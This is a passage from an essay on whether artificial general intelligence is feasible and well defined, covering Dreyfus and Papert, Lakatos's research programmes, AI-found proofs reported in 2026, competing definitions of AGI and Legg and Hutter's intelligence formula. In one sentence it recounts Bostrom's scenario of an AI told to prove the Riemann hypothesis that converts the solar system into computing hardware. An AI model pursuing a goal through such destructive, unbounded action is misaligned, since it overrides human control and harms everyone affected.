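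Mitchell's examples have turned out differently. She lists Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, as systems hailed as first steps. Deep Blue led to stronger chess programs but not to more general ones, while OpenAI followed GPT-3 with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which do a far wider range of work. When Mitchell wrote, in mid-2021, AI researchers were still debating whether larger networks and more data could produce real understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. People still disagree about whether this line of models ends in AGI, but those who called GPT-3 a step toward more general systems were right. The mistake Dreyfus identified is to assume without a reason that an improvement leads further, but sometimes there is a reason to think it does.

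### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers long before this. In them, Dreyfus argued that AI had stagnated after some early successes and that the limit of what anyone could program was near. Papert (1968) asked in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* how Dreyfus measured progress and how much progress would refute the claim of stagnation. He complained that Dreyfus had tried to answer neither question and treated the failure of one method as a sign that the problem had no solution.

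Papert's best example was chess. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program was not a significant development, the boundary Dreyfus called near was further away than most human players ever get, and if it was significant, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary did not work.

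Papert also distinguished four kinds of barrier that might prevent an intelligent robot. Turing barriers are absolute, because they concern things that no finite machine can do. Theory barriers come from the limits of current knowledge, economic barriers from a lack of money, and people barriers from a lack of talented researchers. The missing halfway test looks like a theory barrier, and perhaps partly a people barrier, since so few people were looking for one. A sceptic who concludes from its absence that AGI is impossible is treating that absence as a sign of a Turing barrier, and needs an argument for doing so. Even Dreyfus did not think that all machines faced a Turing barrier. In a 1967 passage that Papert quotes, he accepted that the brain is an information-processing device that behaves intelligently, and criticised only digital computers.

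Papert was less convincing when he said that watching machines perform was enough to demonstrate steady progress. Chess programs improved for another thirty years, until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, without becoming more general. Dreyfus could reasonably have compared this to climbing to the top of a tree in an attempt to reach the moon.

Papert had a better argument from the history of aviation. The first aviators built whole aeroplanes and flew them, but some later contributions came from metallurgists and mathematicians who could do neither. An outsider who judges researchers by how much finished intelligence they have produced will therefore see stagnation just as the field starts to mature. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and spectators couldn't see one of their main ideas, which was to rely on the pilot to keep the aircraft stable. Aviation experts could recognise such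 contributions because they agreed on a good deal about flight. AGI researchers had no comparable agreement about intelligence, so even they could not agree on whether their field was making progress that outsiders couldn't see.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by its record over many years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he described a programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the belt. Lakatos accepted this, since even Newton's followers did it. He called a programme progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions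 keep failing and its supporters explain the failures away.

Newton's theory was progressive because Edmond Halley could use it to predict where and when a comet would return decades later. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. It happened in Russia instead, and they explained this only afterwards.

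A research programme can go a long time without an expected result and still be healthy. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838. By then they had long accepted that the Earth moves, and they had good reason to keep working with the theory because it was succeeding in other areas. A programme that lacks intermediate results needs similar successes to support it.

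AGI researchers have repeatedly replaced their tests, including chess, *Jeopardy!*, IQ questions and now the Turing test. By Lakatos's standard, replacing a test is fine if the new one comes with a prediction that could fail. Adams and colleagues, for example, predicted that any robot able to pass the coffee test could also learn similar household chores. If the new test only rules out the latest system to pass, the replacement is a sign of degeneration. Goertzel and Wigmore's advice that AGI developers should not worry much about producing compelling intermediate results is also such a sign, because a team could follow it for thirty years without learning whether it was wrong. To his credit, Goertzel also predicted a sudden jump in ability once a system was nearly complete, which observers could look for.

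Scepticism can also become a degenerating research programme. Its core claim is that machines of a certain kind cannot be generally intelligent, and the AI effect can serve as its protective belt. Papert described how a sceptic can always demand another step. If a machine plays good chess, the sceptic says that someone programmed it and it didn't learn. If it did learn, the sceptic says that it learned under special conditions and not through ordinary conversation. Sceptics who won't name any test they would accept can't be refuted, because they have predicted nothing.

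Dreyfus made risky predictions, with mixed results. He did badly on chess, but he correctly predicted that symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules, would have trouble with everyday common sense. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus called symbolic AI "a perfect example" of a degenerating programme. They were much more hopeful about neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units.

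Neural networks seemed to have failed by 1970. Marvin Minsky and Papert had published a book showing that networks with a single layer could not compute certain simple functions, and many researchers took the result to apply to networks in general. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that the proofs did not apply to networks with more layers. Papert had accused Dreyfus of inferring too much from the failure of one method, but he had helped the field make the same mistake. Someone in 1975 could have cited many disappointing results to argue that neural networks were a dead end. They would have been wrong, since today's large language models are neural networks with many layers.

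This history suggests that judging a research programme tells us little about whether its goal is reachable, because another programme may get there by a different route. Even the judgement of the programme is provisional. *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), from a lecture course by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, describes Lakatos's view that staying with a degenerating programme is risky but can be rational, since it might recover. Critics reasonably objected that this left his supposedly strict standard with very little force. The standard can show that AGI researchers or their critics have stopped taking risks, but not which of them is right.

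### The mathematics of 2026

The most direct evidence about feasibility is what machines can do, and in 2026 some of the strongest evidence came from mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out the results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

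The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, volunteers who work on Lean and its mathematical library certified it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. These checks did not depend on an examiner's impression, so a proof that only seemed correct could not have passed.

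The history of the Riemann hypothesis also counts against premise 2. It had an excellent final test, since a proof either works or doesn't, but mathematicians had proved many partial results without a good way to tell how close these brought them to a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The goal was feasible and very near, but even the experts could not tell. The comparison with AGI is imperfect, because a half-built machine can at least do something, but it shows that a goal can be reachable without an accepted halfway test.

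These results are some evidence that AGI is feasible. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If machines had a built-in limit that kept them short of general intelligence, it might have shown up on such a problem. Claude is also a general-purpose model, unlike Deep Blue. Suppose, again only for illustration, that results like these are three times as likely if AGI is feasible as if it isn't. Someone whose belief had fallen to 39 percent because of the missing tests would then raise it to about 65 percent.

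A sceptic can argue for a smaller factor than three. Alpöge is an expert who guided Claude for months, so the proof shows what a person and a machine can do together. OpenAI's release of several hundred mathematical results in October is better evidence of what a machine can do with little help, because most of them came from a single prompt, according to a summary of press coverage in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Williams also raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Developers can check a proof automatically, which gives a model reliable feedback to learn from, but they can't check a wedding plan that way. OpenAI also reported in November that its agents were completing a growing share of its research tasks unaided.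 This work is somewhat broader, though a lot of it is still coding.

Even with a smaller factor, the evidence makes it harder to maintain that AGI is impossible. It doesn't answer the objection that AGI is ill-defined, because people with incompatible definitions can all accept the same proof. It also does little to help researchers tell how far they have come, since the proof may mean that superintelligence is close, or that a machine can be brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at much else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as an obvious warning sign, and compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams traces part of the problem's reputation to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the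 solar system into computing hardware. But Bostrom's story is about a harmless-sounding goal that leads to disaster, and it doesn't propose the proof as a measure of how advanced an AI is.

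## Whether AGI is defined well enough to build toward

Mathematicians could agree that a machine had proved the Riemann hypothesis because the hypothesis has an exact statement and programs can check proofs. AGI has no exact definition and no agreed way to check whether a system qualifies, and its critics say engineers can't work toward a goal that vague.

An engineering target is well defined if it has a recognisable end state and a gauge. The end state is recognisable if people who examine the product can agree that it is finished. A gauge is a way to tell whether a design change brings the product closer to that state.

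A goal can have a recognisable end state even if there is no way to measure progress toward it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) illustrates this with a borrowed example of someone looking for a diamond in a huge, dark room. The searcher will recognise the diamond on picking it up, but until then can't tell whether a step leads toward it. Progress can also be measurable when the end state is unclear. A hospital that wants to be safe can count infections every month, though nobody can name the number at which it becomes safe.

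Goertzel and Wigmore thought AGI was like the diamond. Many critics think it has no clear end state either.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features that make a problem well structured. A machine can apply a definite test to any proposed solution. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between, every possible move, and anything it might learn along the way. If the problem involves the real world, the solver can predict exactly what each action will do. All of this takes a feasible amount of computation.

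Simon, one of the founders of AI, thought that very few problems have all six features. Even chess lacks some of them. A best move exists in principle, but no player can calculate it, so players and programs rely on rough estimates of how good a position is. Simon thought the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems was one of degree and depended partly on how powerful the solver was.

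Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem was designing a house. The architect starts with a few wishes and a budget, and has no definite test of a good design. Nobody could list in advance all the shapes and materials an architect might consider, which include ice and camel hides. Architects cope by dividing the work. A heating system, for instance, has to keep the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, and an engineer can check whether a design does that. Simon described such a problem as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. He quoted an account of the British navy designing a battleship, in which some fourteen departments each handled their own part and then met to settle conflicts.

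People finish houses and battleships, so ill-structured problems can be solved. This is only partly reassuring about AGI. Architects know from earlier houses which parts a house needs and how to divide the work so that the parts fit together. AGI researchers have the human brain as a working example but no agreed list of its essential parts, so they can't divide the work as confidently.

Roitblat, who counts AGI among the ill-structured problems, thinks that building it will also depend on insight, and partial progress toward an insight is very hard to see. Roitblat gives the example of working out whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Someone could try arrangements for years without getting closer to an answer. The dominoes can't cover the board, because each one covers one square of each colour and the two missing corners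 have the same colour, and anyone who notices this solves the problem at once.

Roitblat nevertheless writes that general intelligence "may be achievable", given discoveries that are hard to predict. That position is consistent, because someone can believe general intelligence is possible without knowing how far away it is.

Roitblat also claims that current models can report insights found on the web but can't solve insight problems that nobody has solved before. This is hard to reconcile with the open mathematical problems that language models solved in 2026. The claim about measurement still stands, however, because those solutions surprised even experts.

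### The case against the definition

In 2012, Adams and colleagues, who drew up the AGI roadmap, wrote that human general intelligence is so varied that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible, and they settled for a pragmatic, high-level goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) groups the roadmap with other accounts of AGI whose initial aim is only a common framework for comparing results. Such a framework is useful, but researchers can share one without agreeing on the end goal.

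Some researchers rejected the term altogether. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* quotes three who had been asked when human-level AI would arrive. Pat Hayes, a former president of the main American AI association, did not accept the notion as meaningful. William Uther did not think the term was well defined, and Alan Bundy did not think the concept was well formed. These short answers to a question about dates show that the doubt was respectable, but they give little argument for it.

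*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a much fuller case, describing six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals without noticing. Another is "generality debt", in which people put off deciding what a tool should do because it is promised to be general.

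One list gives eight meanings that researchers have attached to generality, including the variety of tasks a system can already do, its ability to learn any task, and its performance on tasks that were absent from its training. Suppose one robot can do a thousand household jobs but can't learn another, while a second can do only ten but learns a new one every day. Which is nearer to AGI depends on whether generality means the variety of tasks or the ability to learn. Two teams could make opposite changes to the same robot and both report progress, so the disagreement affects how progress is measured as well as what counts as AGI.

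Researchers could try to define AGI better, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. But they prefer many specific goals to a single one, and they think the word is now so hyped that no careful definition could fix it. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That may be a better goal, but it is no easier to measure than AGI, and people disagree about it at least as much. Their recommendation of specific goals is stronger, because a team that wants to detect a certain cancer on scans can tell whether it is improving.

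Vague definitions have also caused practical trouble. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to a different standard, under which AGI would be reached when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any OpenAI announcement that it had reached AGI.

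In the AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if AGI is as momentous as the atomic bomb, its arrival should be as obvious. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its milestone once a bomb exploded. But when OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some well-informed people called it AGI and others saw only a marginal improvement.

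Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- **Effects on the world**, such as outperforming people at most jobs. These depend on laws, habits and other inventions as well as on the system, so nobody can test for them in a laboratory.
- **Inner workings**, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe these well enough, and systems keep passing the tests that were supposed to reveal them.
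- **Behaviour on benchmarks.** Developers can raise the scores without making a system much more useful.

This explains well why the definitions disappoint people, but it is a better argument against planning around an announcement of AGI than against trying to build it. Nobody can name the day cars became reliable, but engineers made them more reliable over decades because they could measure their progress, for example by counting breakdowns per thousand miles. Weak benchmarks are therefore a more serious problem for AGI researchers than imprecise definitions.

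### Is any intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to the word "general". In December 2025 he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). His favourite example is chess, which people play badly compared with computers.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops the argument that human intelligence isn't general. People are good at what evolution prepared them for and can't see most of what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program that beats him easily is not hard to write. The paper argues that a useful goal for the field must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that popular definitions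 of AGI fail at least one of these conditions. It considers definitions based on matching people inconsistent because they treat human intelligence as general.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

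LeCun is probably right about that fraction, but it matters less than he suggests. A machine that matched people across the broad range of cognitive tasks would be just as useful, and just as hard to build, whether or not we called it general. The charge of inconsistency applies to the name, and the demand that a goal be assessable is more important. Goldfeder and colleagues take this demand to mean that the goal should lead to clear subgoals and come with a metric of progress. They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. But a system may learn languages quickly and cooking slowly, so someone still has to decide how much each task counts. They restrict the tasks to those with "utility" and leave others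 to define it.

### Working with a rough definition

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, replied to the three doubters in 2013 that research often starts with rough definitions and makes them exact later. Mathematicians used numbers for thousands of years before anyone defined them in the modern sense. Engineers have talked about self-driving cars since the 1930s without settling what counts as one. A car that followed a buried cable might have counted, and so might the car that steered itself for 98.2 percent of a trip across the United States in 1995. By 2013 Google's cars had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they still had trouble with snow.

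The example shows that engineers can work without a precisely defined end state. But the 98.2 percent figure is a good measure of progress, because a car that needs less help from its driver is closer to driving itself. Muehlhauser noted this difference in a footnote, writing that AI researchers also have many precise measures of performance, but that it is difficult to know how much each improvement contributes to AGI.

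In a later post, MIRI offered four tests as possible working definitions, in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot college student test and the employment test. The employment test comes from Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI, who proposed testing whether machines could do economically important jobs. Muehlhauser leaned toward it and suggested listing the jobs and setting a vocational exam for each.

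Counting the exams a system passes would give a rough measure of progress, but a company could write a separate program for each exam and end up with only a bundle of narrow programs. The post also warns that earlier signposts had misled people. I. J. Good, a statistician who wrote about superhuman machines, said in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of building one. Simon and his colleagues had been more careful in 1958. They thought a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect, but allowed that it might work by a trick, much as a wheel does the work of a leg. Muehlhauser expected to replace his own definition within 20 years.

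DeepMind researchers tried to provide a way to measure progress toward AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works internally. It should cover both how well the system performs and how many kinds of task it can handle. It should include learning new skills but need not include physical work. It should be based on what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to use. It should rely on realistic tasks that people value, and it should describe a path with several stages. The paper then rates systems by performance and, separately, as narrow or general.

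| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services in which people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
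| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

To reach a given level of AGI, a model has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues thought the "Competent AGI" level came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Models are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so at the Competent level a model has to write English as well as a typical fluent writer.

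The levels improve on a single threshold for AGI because they let people say exactly what they disagree about, but they don't yet provide a way to measure progress. "Most cognitive tasks" has no meaning until someone lists the tasks, and Morris and colleagues say that unambiguous ratings will need a standard set. If a model reaches the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 30th in planning a family holiday, its rating will depend on how many mathematical tasks the list contains. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, begins to address this gap by proposing a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

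The levels also classify breadth coarsely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised them for treating generality as something a system either has or lacks, and proposed five degrees of it. An intermediate test has to detect the stages between narrow and general, which a table with only two columns cannot represent.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

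Early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that, by reasonable standards, current language models are already generally intelligent. Weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported Hassabis's view that existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

Chen and colleagues began by removing demands they considered unfair. A machine shouldn't have to be perfect, know everything or do every cognitive task, since no person meets those standards. Nor does it need to think as people do or surpass them. They then described three tiers of evidence, as Erika Johnson explains in an account for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any person achieves. They judged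 that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November is arguably an example of the highest.

Their critics mostly accepted that the models could do these things but denied that this was enough. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition. In their view, AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and high scores on well-known tests are weak evidence of that. They also dismiss the mathematical results of the time as quick recombinations of known techniques, sometimes applied to merely obscure problems. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, which weakens that part of their case but not their complaint about reliability.

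Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all human cognitive tasks, but call it bias when critics include tasks that need a body. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require a system to form its own goals. Chen and colleagues had already argued that an oracle that speaks only when questioned could still be intelligent. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all, because a big enough table of stored answers could in principle produce the right replies without any intelligence.

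Maudlin's table is a good argument about what intelligence is, but it matters less to engineers. No one could build a table that large, and a machine that did everything people can do would be what most AGI researchers wanted, whatever philosophers called it. The disputes over bodies, goals and reliability are more damaging, because they concern what the machine must be able to do. People with access to the same models and much the same test results couldn't agree whether the work was finished, though Goertzel and Wigmore had expected that to be the easy part.

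Chen and colleagues reasonably answer that "there is no 'bright line' test" and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. People clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators clearly don't. Many useful words work like this. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, but a 40-year-old is one. Engineers could therefore aim for a machine so capable and reliable that nearly all the critics would accept it as AGI. That goal would be recognisable even without an exact threshold, but engineers would still need a way to measure their progress toward it.

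### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most ambitious attempt at an exact measure of intelligence predates all of these disputes. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the levels paper, published *Universal Intelligence* with Marcus Hutter in 2007. *Universal Intelligence* expresses in mathematics the informal idea that a more intelligent agent reaches its goals in more kinds of environments.

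An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, its environment sends back an observation and a reward. An environment could be a maze, a card game or a stock market, as long as a computer program could simulate it. Legg and Hutter scaled the rewards so that the total in any environment is never more than 1. An agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. Simple environments therefore count most, in the spirit of Occam's razor, and the infinite sum is finite.

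This looks like the theory-independent measure that Goertzel and Wigmore wanted. It ignores how an agent works, and it covers too many environments for a programmer to prepare for each one. The formula doesn't specify which score would count as human-level, but researchers could in principle set one by testing people.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as not feasible, because no finite machine can do well in every computable environment. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the theorem in its usual form gives all possible problems equal weight, whereas the definition gives simple environments far more weight. An agent can also score highly without doing well everywhere, just as a student can have a high average with some poor marks.

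More immediately, nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment and there are infinitely many environments to try. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness approximated the score by generating random programs in a very simple programming language and using each one as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, which roughly reproduces the formula's weights. The researchers cut off programs that ran for too long, let each agent interact with a large sample of the rest, and averaged its rewards.

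The scores ranked the agents in a sensible order. An agent that acted at random did worst, scoring about zero. An agent that favoured whichever action had brought the best reward so far did better, followed by several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, a program that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead, scored highest. So the formula can lead to a working test that separates weak agents from stronger ones. However, all of these agents were very far from AGI, and the environments were meaningless streams of symbols that a person might find baffling.

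### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent B's is 0.3 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. In one language, the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the card game takes 4. In another, the lengths are reversed.

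| Language | Weight of the maze | Weight of the card game | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze is simpler | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Card game is simpler | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The agents have not changed, but the more intelligent one in the first language is the less intelligent one in the second.

Switching languages changes the length of any shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can run in another if a translator comes with it. This gave theorists some reason to hope that the choice of language wouldn't matter much. A 100-bit translator is negligible when compressing a huge file, but Legg and Hutter's formula puts the length in an exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion.

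In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. They choose a machine on which one environment has a very short description and so gets nearly all the weight. That environment can reward an agent for following the foolish policy exactly and give it nothing once it does anything else. They also proved that AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine, scores close to the minimum on other machines. They concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is entirely subjective.

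Leike and Hutter also showed that no agent is more intelligent than any other across all computable environments if we drop the weights and require the more intelligent agent to do at least as well in every environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, some computable environment rewards what the first one did and punishes what the second one did, and another does the opposite.

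The machines in these proofs are contrived, and nobody would choose them in good faith. Researchers could agree on a small, natural language, as Legg and Veness did in practice, and get scores that everyone can reproduce. But two reasonable languages can rank the same two agents differently, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two objects is longer. To defend one ranking, researchers have to justify the weights it gives to different environments, and that requires a view about which abilities matter to intelligence. A theory-independent measure was largely meant to avoid relying on such a view.

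Some comparisons are still possible, because the result depends on including all computable environments, most of which nobody cares about. If people can agree on a limited list of tasks, one system may do at least as well as another on all of them, and then no weighting of the tasks ranks it lower. A new language model sometimes comes close to this when its makers compare it with the previous one. People with different theories of intelligence can then agree that the new model is better at the listed tasks, but they can't use the list to agree on how much better it is overall, or to compare it with a robot that cooks well and can't do algebra.

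## The reply that general intelligence appears only when nearly complete

Agreeing on a list of tasks would help little if a half-built AGI failed nearly all of them. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that it would fail them, and that narrow programs would do better on every task. They started from a loose idea about complex systems and made it more specific.

### Trickiness and cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore called a high-level property of a system "tricky" if small changes in the system's details can change it greatly. A car's ability to drive is tricky because removing the fuel pump eliminates it, whereas the car's weight isn't tricky because removing one small part hardly changes it. They suggested that general intelligence is also tricky, at least in a machine with limited computing resources.

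One reason general intelligence might appear only when nearly complete is cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that it depends on several components that help one another and achieve little on their own. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) describes several processes in one system helping each other past their bottlenecks. In OpenCog, the AGI system Goertzel was building, different processes handle different kinds of memory, such as facts, skills and past experiences. Each can get stuck when there are too many possibilities to search through. For example, a robot trying to open a jar could try a huge number of movements, but a memory of somebody twisting off a lid would narrow these to a few.

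Goertzel and Wigmore imagined an AGI that needs ten components. It has human-level intelligence with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They didn't claim that anyone had such a list, and they expected there to be many routes to AGI, some with fewer components. They thought the same pattern could appear in a system with no separate parts, only underlying quantities that vary continuously.

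*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* later restated the idea in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the relations between them. Goertzel hoped this would lead to theorems linking synergy to general intelligence. Such theorems need a definition of synergy, but defining it isn't evidence that real minds work this way.

### Why synergy alone is not enough

If synergy were the only obstacle, a good halfway test might still exist. Suppose an AGI with eight of its ten components could get through a first day in an unfamiliar office, slowly and with many mistakes, and no narrow program could do it at all. A day in an office would then be a good halfway test, even though the incomplete system would do poorly compared with a person, because it only has to do better than narrow programs.

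Goertzel and Wigmore therefore added a stronger assumption, which they called tricky cognitive synergy. They supposed that for any task, there is a system that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six could. If so, a narrow program can beat the unfinished AGI at whatever task an examiner chooses, so passing the test is no sign of progress.

The conclusion follows easily because the assumption nearly restates it. Researchers couldn't name a task on which a half-built AGI would beat every narrow program, and tricky cognitive synergy is the hypothesis that no such task exists. The reasons given for the hypothesis are more useful. Components that have to work together may be harder to build and more complicated, because each must handle its interactions with all the others as well as its own task. This matched experience with OpenCog, where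 fitting a process into the whole system usually took more work than preparing a similar one for use alone. That experience is decent evidence that general components take more work to build, but weaker evidence that they perform worse, since a component that is hard to build may still work well.

The assumption also allows a different narrow program for each task, so it doesn't imply that any one narrow program could beat the unfinished AGI on a long list of tasks its builders had never seen. Goertzel granted in the comments that surprise tasks had promise, but he predicted that AGI programs would do badly on them until their performance suddenly jumped.

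Goertzel and Wigmore advised AGI developers not to worry "all that much" about producing compelling intermediate results. They wrote that two thirds of an AGI may not be much use, just as two thirds of a human brain may not be. A team with nothing impressive to show might still be on the right path, and comparing its system with narrow programs on specific tasks could be badly misleading.

### A task with ten steps

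A system can start to succeed suddenly even if its parts improve gradually. Suppose a task has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, and a single failure ruins the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that the whole task works |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
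| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 50 to 70 percent is a lot of progress, but success on the whole task is still only about 3 percent. When the rate on each step later goes from 90 to 99 percent, success on the whole task rises from 35 to 90 percent. Someone who measured only success on the whole task would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

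A test of each step would have shown progress throughout. Even a test of the whole task would show it, given enough attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, 100 attempts will probably produce no successes, but 10,000 will produce about ten. If the team then raises the success rate of each step from 50 to 60 percent, 10,000 attempts will produce about sixty.

So late success doesn't by itself prevent measuring progress. The parts must also be hard to test separately. Synergy can make them so, because a component that does little alone gives a tester little to measure. Sometimes people can stand in for the missing components. In Adams and colleagues' school scenario, hidden staff could see and hear for the system, and in the informal coffee trial a person carried out the physical actions for a language model. A team can use this method to test its planning component before building the rest.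 The method fails for any component whose job nobody can describe or do by hand.

### An excuse that also suits failure

A failing team can cite the advice not to worry about intermediate results as easily as a team that is on track. Imagine that one team has built seven of the ten right components and another has built seven that will never lead to general intelligence. Neither system can do much, and both teams can explain this by saying they haven't finished. The first team also doesn't know whether it needs ten components or thirty. If adding an eighth makes no difference, the new component may be faulty, or it may need the ninth before it can help.

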